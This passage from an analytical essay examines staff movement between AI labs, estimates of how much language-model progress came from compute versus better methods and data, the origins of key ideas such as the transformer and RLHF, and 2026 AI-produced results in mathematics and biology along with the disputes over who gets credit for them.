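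The destinations are more informative. In the past year, 25 percent of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, so at most 40 percent went to universities or research-first start-ups. Some who joined competitors may have expected more freedom there, but staff also told Nolan about large cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. He may do fundamental research there, but his move doesn't count as a rejection of commercial AI labs.

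Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, because these specialists made up 19.2 percent of leavers and only 15.6 percent of joiners. This seems to be a mistake, because if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Their number probably rose, even if their share of the staff fell. DeepMind also gained expertise in robotics and in machine learning for science, which doesn't fit the idea that it was hiring only to improve Gemini.

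Thirteen of the 29 people named as authors on the 2021 AlphaFold paper have left DeepMind. That is about 11 percent of the remaining group each year, so the loss of the team is also less striking than it sounds. However, the five-year average doesn't show that several of the most important members left within a few weeks in 2026.

None of these figures separates research from engineering, let alone fundamental from applied research. If a lab replaced 50 theorists with 50 specialists in making chips run faster, Zeki's total would stay the same. The data are useful mainly for checking the stories about departures, and they suggest that money and competition between labs explain more of the movement than a desire to do basic science does.

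### Where the witnesses agree

In a March 2026 podcast, transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, Karpathy said that lab employees have large financial incentives and feel pressure about what they say in public, while people outside lose touch with what the labs are building, so their judgment starts to drift. He joined Anthropic two months later. Because both groups are imperfect witnesses, points on which people with opposing interests agree deserve the most weight, as do admissions that don't help the speaker.

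Lab leaders and researchers who have left agree that competition makes long-term research harder, but they disagree about how well the labs withstand it. Tworek and Sutskever both say competition has this effect, though the claim helps justify their decisions to leave. Hassabis had less reason to say it. He told Fry that the race between companies and countries "makes it hard to do sort of rigorous science at the same time," although he thought DeepMind was getting the balance right. Chen described the temptation to release a small update that puts a lab ahead for a few weeks, and said OpenAI resists it.

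Chollet, Sutskever and Tworek also agree that the labs have become too similar. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because Sutskever used to be Tworek's boss, Tworek quoted Sutskever's views when explaining his own, and all three favor approaches that the labs have neglected. But Chollet worked at a different company and made the complaint well before the other two, so they are probably not all repeating one person's opinion.

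Insiders disagree about whether the labs do less exploratory work than they used to. Chen, who joined OpenAI in 2018, says the original research culture is still there, while Tworek, who joined a year later, found that he could no longer do the research he wanted. Even the critics don't claim that exploratory work has disappeared. Tworek spent years on a risky idea at OpenAI and saw it succeed, and Sutskever objected to how the labs use their experimental compute.

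Chen may be thinking of the amount of research and Tworek of its share. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had about 30 employees when Tworek joined. If all 30 did fundamental research then, and only a tenth of Chen's 500 researchers did in 2025, the number of people doing it would have risen from 30 to 50 while their share fell from 100 percent to 10 percent.

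## Where the gains in AI came from

Several groups have tried to measure how much of the improvement in language models came from extra compute and how much from better methods. Up to 2023, compute seems to have contributed somewhat more than half, and two ideas may account for most of the rest. Estimates for the years since then differ widely.

### Dividing a gain between compute and methods

Suppose a new training method reaches the old level of performance with a tenth of the compute. Each chip is then worth ten chips running the old method, and algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute, $E$, is physical compute, $C$, multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year, $A$:

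$$E = C \times A \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log E = \log C + \log A$$

Gains from more compute and better methods multiply, so there is no natural way to divide the credit between them until logarithms turn the product into a sum. If a lab uses 100 times as much compute as before, with methods that are 10 times as efficient, its effective compute rises 1,000-fold. The base-10 logarithms are 2 for compute and 1 for methods, so compute accounts for two thirds of the gain on this scale.

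Researchers can't observe $A$ directly, so they infer it from how much less compute newer models need to match older ones. $A$ therefore includes everything that improves a model without adding operations, from deep ideas to bug fixes.

### The 2024 estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They gathered test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which methods improve steadily with time:

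$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-g(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-h(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $Y$ the year. The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little text. The rates $g$ and $h$ set how fast better methods shrink each error when model size and the amount of text stay the same. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and kept one that predicted the loss of held-out models well.

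"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, it estimates that better methods gave a gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The base-10 logarithms of these gains are 4.3 and 6, so compute accounts for 58 percent of the total on a log scale. Both estimates look high, since nine years of halving every 8.4 months gives only about 7,400-fold, and nine years of compute doubling every six months gives about 260,000-fold. Compute's share is still 58 percent with these lower figures.

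Ho and colleagues also divided the fall in prediction error itself among the factors behind it, using Shapley values, which average how much each factor helps over every possible order of adding them. By this measure, scale accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement. Its share was about 59 percent between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, and about 93 percent between an early transformer and GPT-3. The higher figures reflect how fast labs increased their compute after 2018, since the rate at which methods improved did not clearly fall.

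The study has serious weaknesses, and Ho and colleagues stated several of them. Nobody observed a 22,000-fold saving, because nobody trained a 2014 design with 2023 quantities of compute. Compute and methods improved together, so researchers can't cleanly separate their effects in the data. Ho and colleagues also assumed that all labs have equally good methods in any given year. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the February 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

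### Which innovations mattered

A statistical trend doesn't show which inventions produced it. To identify them, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reverting one component of a modern system at a time to an older version. They tested the activation functions, the method for tracking word order, the normalization of the network's internal signals, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), and measured how much extra compute each older version needed to reach the same loss.

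Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave only a 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM, the standard network design before the transformer, rather than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76-fold. That is still about 290 times smaller than Ho's figure of 22,000.

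Gundlach and colleagues thought the missing gains might appear only at larger scale, so they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they undid several of the improvements made to transformers since 2017, the loss still fell almost as fast with added compute.

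They then extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

On these figures, two changes account for 88 percent of the progress in methods, and a lab that never scaled up would have seen little of that progress. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a lab invents nothing new and trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year. The model's efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

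This is the most informative study of the question, but it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude from small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25 percent, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain, although the total could be far off. They ran no experiments on training data, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning because it stops at 2023.

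*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. Labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looked for such methods. If so, labs with a fixed supply of chips might have found more improvements that help small models.

### Newer estimates

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling vary widely. In his 2026 essay, Ho guessed about tenfold a year, counting gains from post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, includes an alternative calculation that gives 16. The paper measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing model's ability falls. Reproducing an ability is easier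 than reaching a new one, partly because a smaller model can learn from a larger model's answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses more cautious figures. Each year, training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold and efficiency improves two- to sixfold. The logarithmic formula converts these rates into shares of the gains.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of the total gain |
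|---|---|
| 2× | 70% |
| 3× | 59% |
| 6× | 47% |
| 10× | 41% |

Whether recent progress came mainly from scale thus depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of five.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using a regression that separates the effect of compute from those of release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50 percent would score about 69. Methods shared across the industry also improved about 7.5-fold over the period.

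That last result may rest on an overestimate of how much compute grew. Mertens and colleagues compare the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with GPT-4.5, and estimate that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips behind GPT-4.5 imply very roughly 2 × 10²⁶, a few hundred times as many. If the 5,000-fold figure refers to these two models, it is too high, and methods probably contributed more than the study suggests.

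Methods mattered much more away from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold. Microsoft appeared to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, but it trained some of its small models on text that larger models had written, and the calculation excludes the compute used for the larger models. Even within one company, the more efficient models used compute about 41 times as efficiently as the less efficient ones, which suggests that methods can vary widely within a single lab.

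Much of the apparent progress in methods may be progress in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge points out that older models learned mostly from barely filtered web pages, while newer ones train on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and practice questions. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

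They describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data, but that figure is the ratio of the two multipliers. On a log scale, data contributed about two thirds of the combined gain. They also say the two gains are mostly independent, but the newest data and recipe together gave a saving of only about 15-fold, compared with the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. They tested small models and warn that large ones may benefit less from careful filtering. They add that many design improvements were valuable mainly because they let very large training runs proceed without crashes or runaway errors, a benefit that tests on small models would miss.

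If data is the main source of the gains, less of the gain looks like fundamental research, since much of the work is filtering and testing. But why a network learns more from some text than from other text is a general question.

### Where four ideas came from

Eight people, most of them at Google Brain or Google Research, published the transformer in June 2017 after a small project to build a better translation system. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, or 672 chip-hours, which would cost very roughly $1,000 to rent, not counting salaries and failed attempts. The transformer's central mechanism, attention, lets a network give more weight to the words that matter most. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, then all at universities, had used it for translation in 2014. Google began using a transformer-based model in its search engine in October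 2019.

In 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported scaling laws showing that error fell predictably as models and datasets grew. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work in January 2020, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. By June, OpenAI was offering customers access to GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest of those models.

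Their advice on how to scale turned out to be wrong. They recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model about 5.4 times as large and its training text only 1.9 times as large. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers who had trained more than 400 models concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much training text, and it performed better. Google had applied the lesson to its Bard chatbot by May 2023. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the original error partly to using small models and leaving some parameters out of the count, so the correction came from doing the earlier research more carefully at larger scale.

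Training from human feedback started as safety research. In June 2017 a small group, mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted machines to learn goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The general approach had precedents in university robotics. OpenAI later applied it to language and hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, which became its default model for paying customers in January 2022. The extra training took less than 2 percent as much compute as training GPT-3.

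Reinforcement learning for reasoning has the least complete history. OpenAI wanted models that could solve harder problems, and took about 15 months to get from its first convincing results to o1. It has not disclosed the cost or the size of the original team. DeepSeek, which had o1 as an example, later put the cost of reinforcement learning for its R1 model at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the base model's final training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer. Reasoning models drew on decades of academic reinforcement learning, DeepMind's game-playing systems and a 2022 finding at Google that models do better when prompted to write out intermediate steps.

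All four ideas matured inside companies, and at least three of them cost a trivial amount to develop compared with a modern training run. A lab could therefore spend a tiny share of its budget on such work and still depend heavily on it. A company that needed quick results would have found it hard to wait more than two years for them from the transformer and more than four from human feedback. The scaling laws and the reasoning work yielded results much sooner.

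### Hassabis's 90 percent

In April 2026 Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told the investor Harry Stebbings that "about 90% of the breakthroughs that underpin the modern AI industry" came from Google Brain, Google Research or DeepMind. In Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, a transcript of the interview, he limits the claim to roughly the last 15 years and gives AlphaGo, reinforcement learning and transformers as examples. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* finds the claim broadly consistent with the academic record but calls it a positioning statement.

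The four ideas give very different scores depending on how one awards credit.

| Idea | Credit only for the main first demonstration | Credit shared among main contributors | Credit for any important part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scaling laws and their correction | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Training from human feedback | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 0 | 0 | 1 |
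| Google and DeepMind's share | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Four ideas are too few to estimate a percentage, but they show that Hassabis's claim depends on what "done by" means. He is right if it means that Google or DeepMind contributed something important. By the same standard, OpenAI could claim three of the four ideas and universities could claim several.

Epoch AI's 2023 tally of methods used in large language models is a somewhat better test. OpenAI's methods appeared about a third as often as those from Google outside DeepMind, and DeepMind's appeared less often than Meta's. Even if these four labs had contributed every method, Google and DeepMind's combined share would be at most about three quarters. The 15 years Hassabis refers to also include the 2012 image-recognition network from the University of Toronto that persuaded much of the field to take neural networks seriously. Google hired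 its creators the following year, after they had done the work. Google and DeepMind together seem to have contributed more than any other company, but probably well under 90 percent of the total.

### Labs with less compute

All four ideas came from organizations that had a lot of compute for their time. That doesn't fit easily with a common view that scarcity makes researchers inventive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the argument for that view, which is that a lab with few chips has to find savings, while a lab about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run will prefer a recipe it trusts.

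DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is the usual example of an efficiency gain. When a transformer writes an answer, it keeps a record of every earlier token, and these records fill the chips' memory. DeepSeek's method compresses each record into a short list of numbers and uses that instead. In the company's V2 model of 2024, it stored 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with the 32,768 that ordinary attention with the same dimensions would have stored. This made long answers much cheaper to produce.

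DeepSeek's other well-known method, group relative policy optimization, saves compute in reinforcement learning. The standard procedure at the time used a second large network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do on each problem. DeepSeek dropped that network. Its procedure has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward, $r_i$, with the rest of the group:

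$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct reasoning more likely.

Both methods are elegant applied research, but they may not have been risky. DeepSeek could test them on smaller models before a large run, as any lab would. DeepSeek also belonged to a hedge fund's founder and had no outside investors, so its patience may have come more from its ownership than from a shortage of chips.

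The argument about risk also has a gap. Suppose an untested method has a one in four chance of halving the cost of a training run and otherwise ruins it. A failure costs $5 million on a small lab's run and $500 million on a large lab's, but the possible saving is also a hundred times larger, so the gamble is equally bad for both. However, the large lab can first test the method in a $5 million experiment, which would cost as much as the small lab's whole run but be only one item in the large lab's research budget. A small lab may still gamble more often because it can't win by following the standard recipe and has fewer customers to lose. That is a reason to expect small labs to take more risks in their final runs, but not to expect more new ideas from them overall.

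Epoch AI similarly argues that scale-dependent methods favor labs with more compute, which can also test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI also estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the compute of o1, though the o1 figure is a guess and DeepSeek had the advantage of going second. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, so it may be less efficient on average than its reputation suggests.

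According to a summary by Stellar Moments, Hassabis said that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it, and asked whether Chinese labs could produce anything as new as the transformer. The question is fair, but most American labs haven't produced anything that new either.

### Ideas, small improvements and scale

Together, the estimates by Ho and Gundlach give a rough account of progress up to 2023. The table assumes a million-fold increase in physical compute and shows the results under both figures for the total efficiency gain.

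| Source of the gain | If methods improved 3,360-fold | If methods improved 22,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 63% | 58% |
| The transformer and the corrected balance of size and text | 33% | 30% |
| Everything else, including data | 4% | 12% |

These shares are approximate because the two studies cover slightly different years and the transformer's gain is an extrapolation. The division between ideas and scale is also partly artificial. Most of the transformer's advantage appeared only because labs trained it with far more compute than its inventors used, and much of that compute would have been wasted on an LSTM. In the second column, a factor of about 17 remains after accounting for the two big changes. The 12-fold gain from data that Patel and Han measured would account for most of it, if that gain held at larger scale and over the same period.

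Small improvements can still add up to a large gain when many people work on them. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, according to 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, about 31-fold, though each record was on average only about 4.6 percent faster than the one before. Because the contest measures time, the speedup includes gains from using the chips more efficiently as well as from better learning. Hardly any of the individual improvements would count as fundamental research.

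Reinforcement learning has changed the mix of new ideas and scaling behind AI progress since 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the right ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the length of tasks that AI agents can finish, also credits reinforcement learning with the faster pace. But labs were multiplying a reinforcement learning budget that had started very small, so part of the gain came from scaling.

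The newest evidence from inside a lab also suggests that chips alone don't explain the gains. After 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff, the evaluator METR estimated how fast the company's models were improving (*METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

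METR's finding makes it harder to divide gains between compute and methods in the usual way. AI assistants run on chips, so some compute now goes into finding better methods but isn't counted in the training run that uses them. Under the formula for effective compute, all of that gain would count as an improvement in methods.

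## What the labs' results in mathematics and science show

AI labs have also produced important results in other fields, including biology, mathematics and theoretical computer science. Many are fundamental by any ordinary standard. It is less clear how much fundamental research the labs did to get them, since a lab can now solve a famous open problem while testing a model it trained for other purposes.

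### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years. For about half a century, researchers tried to predict the shape from the order, with limited success.

In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. DeepMind published the method and the code in 2021, and by 2022 it had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

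About 30 people worked on the project. DeepMind hasn't published the project's full cost, but the final training run used 128 processor cores for about 11 days, which comes to about $34,000 at roughly $1 per core per hour. Salaries and several years of earlier attempts must have cost far more.

Other scientists have used AlphaFold to make their own discoveries. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, Jennifer Doudna's laboratory combined AlphaFold 2's structures with older software to find previously unknown Cas13 enzymes, which belong to the CRISPR family of bacterial defenses. Biologists usually look for such enzymes by searching for similar sequences, but this can miss proteins with a similar shape and a different sequence.

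Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with this kind of AI. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million upfront and up to nearly $3 billion if the drugs succeed. It also helped develop AlphaFold 3, which may be why DeepMind at first withheld that version's code.

AlphaFold was a conventional research project in most respects. Scientists chose a problem, spent years building a system for it and published their work. Newer projects mostly rely on general models. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold was "incredible" but that his company was instead making AI part of scientists' daily work.

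### The proofs of 2026

OpenAI once built specialized systems for mathematics too. In 2022, it described a theorem prover that could solve some problems from textbooks and high school competitions. OpenAI's recent results came from general models.

The first historically significant result, according to Quanta Magazine, was a counterexample that OpenAI announced on May 20, 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed that no arrangement could do much better than a grid, but OpenAI's model found one that did. Human mathematicians improved substantially on the model's result within weeks.

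On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a shrinking, stretching vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, even though the force on the fluid is smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite. OpenAI also produced a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

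OpenAI's largest release came on October 6, with papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. It reports that OpenAI said it had fully solved 63 percent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

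One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate. The conjecture is about networks of points in which each point needs a color and each link has a rule by which the color at one end determines the color at the other. If some coloring satisfies every rule, a computer can find it quickly. According to the conjecture, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to tell a network where the best coloring satisfies almost all the rules, say 99 percent, from one where no coloring satisfies even 1 percent. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

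The theorem limits what many practical algorithms can achieve. For example, one standard problem is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least about 87.8 percent of the maximum, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

Also in October, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians using AI proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November. A computer can't check whether a Lean statement matches the problem it is meant to express, but people can easily check the October statement because it is only nine lines long.

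OpenAI continued to release results through the autumn. In late October its models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve a basic type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables.

On November 24, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization. One is an algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of simple constraints, such as an airline's schedule. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm needs doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-sided shape in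 high dimensions. The proof assistant Lean has checked the disproof.

A company can also produce such results with another company's model. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with its own research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions about data, a quantum computer can't answer on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

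These results easily qualify as fundamental in content. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, wrote that he felt the importance of several of OpenAI's August results "in my bones," one of which addressed a problem he had worked on for years in graduate school. Much of the work also has no practical use in view, which puts the theorems in Bohr's box of Stokes's grid, where AI labs otherwise have little. For example, the October release includes a method for multiplying very large numbers that broke a barrier from the 1960s, but the speedup is too small to be useful.

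### What people did, and what it cost

OpenAI's staff actively steered the Navier–Stokes effort. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents. After about 100 agents had solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to this one. They also used the company's Codex tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

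People seem to have contributed much less to the October results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten.

Understanding the proofs still takes a lot of human work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She found the paper containing the proof so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and said its citations were often irrelevant. But she also said it "invents a completely new bizarre code," and thought there was a lot to learn from it. By the working rule, the result counts as new knowledge that specialists could not have foreseen, even though few people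 understood it when it came out.

The compute was cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and reported results on 9 percent of them. If every attempt cost the same, the whole batch would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost much more than average.

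OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and the problems it tried alongside it. Willison calculated that these tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI used a stronger model whose cost is unknown. On these figures, the two projects cost at most about $19 million, less than 0.1 percent of the $25 billion that OpenAI would spend on research-and-development compute in 2026 if it kept the even split of 2025.

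### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026 and built a laboratory for it. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on September 23, 2026, the company said the group's focus was "fundamental biology research using Claude" and announced its first discovery.

The group asked Claude to look for new systems containing reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 agent sessions. Starting from a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins, the agents scored 3,564 candidate families and wrote 19 reports for people to review. The search would have cost at most about $11,000 at the price per token that Willison used.

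The discovery came from a side investigation, in which an agent read the DNA beside an unusual enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria and found a run of evenly spaced repeats. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. CRISPR has a similar run of repeats, which biologists first noticed as an oddity in bacterial DNA. Anthropic's scientists then found that the virus copies the repeats into distinct short pieces of RNA. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

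Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the finding was new. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), he had worked on the system for four years, and his team had often used Claude and given it important findings. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished work (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

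Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying. He thinks a likelier explanation is that human guidance and prior knowledge shaped the search more than Anthropic's account suggests. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not access them, according to a New York Times report that the Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

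If that is right, Mestre's drafts did not reach the agents through his account. How independent the agents were is still unsettled, because people chose the family of enzymes, designed the system that ran the search and picked which report to follow up. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He called such systems "really good at grunt work" when experts direct them. That undersells the agent, which noticed something nobody had asked it to look for, but he is right that experts had set up the search.

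### Who gets the credit

A similar dispute surrounds Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning about their progress and adopting their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the company's model had solved the simpler problem independently, by totally different means, though its full Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to theirs.

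OpenAI acknowledges that it took up the problem after hearing rumors that others had made progress, and that the pair solved their version first. It says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the central issue as whether scientists can safely use the labs' tools on unpublished work.

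Even without such a dispute, several groups could claim credit. For the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, the startup Physical Superintelligence built and ran the research system, Anthropic trained the model, and other mathematicians wrote the papers the model learned from. Counting by authors' employers would credit only Physical Superintelligence. Counting the proof as Anthropic's research would be too generous, like crediting a microscope maker with every discovery in cell biology, although a microscope, unlike the model, does none of the reasoning.

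Conventions for crediting AI work in papers are unsettled. The title of the enzyme preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, credits AI agents with the discovery, but the six listed authors are all people at Anthropic. Listing people is sensible because somebody has to answer for mistakes, but readers who look only at the author list could take the paper for the work of six biologists. The Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians published in June 2026, focuses more on the people an author list leaves out. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one of the five risks the declaration lists is that models will produce results without citing the human work behind them.

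### By-product or demonstration

One skeptical explanation for these discoveries is that they are a by-product of scaling, because a strong enough general model can prove theorems. The other is that they are demonstrations for customers and investors. Three facts about each project help to test these explanations.

| Result | Who chose the problem | System | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | DeepMind's scientists | Built for proteins | DeepMind |
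| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's staff, after rumors | General model, many agents | OpenAI |
| October 6 results | OpenAI's staff | General model, mostly one agent each | OpenAI |
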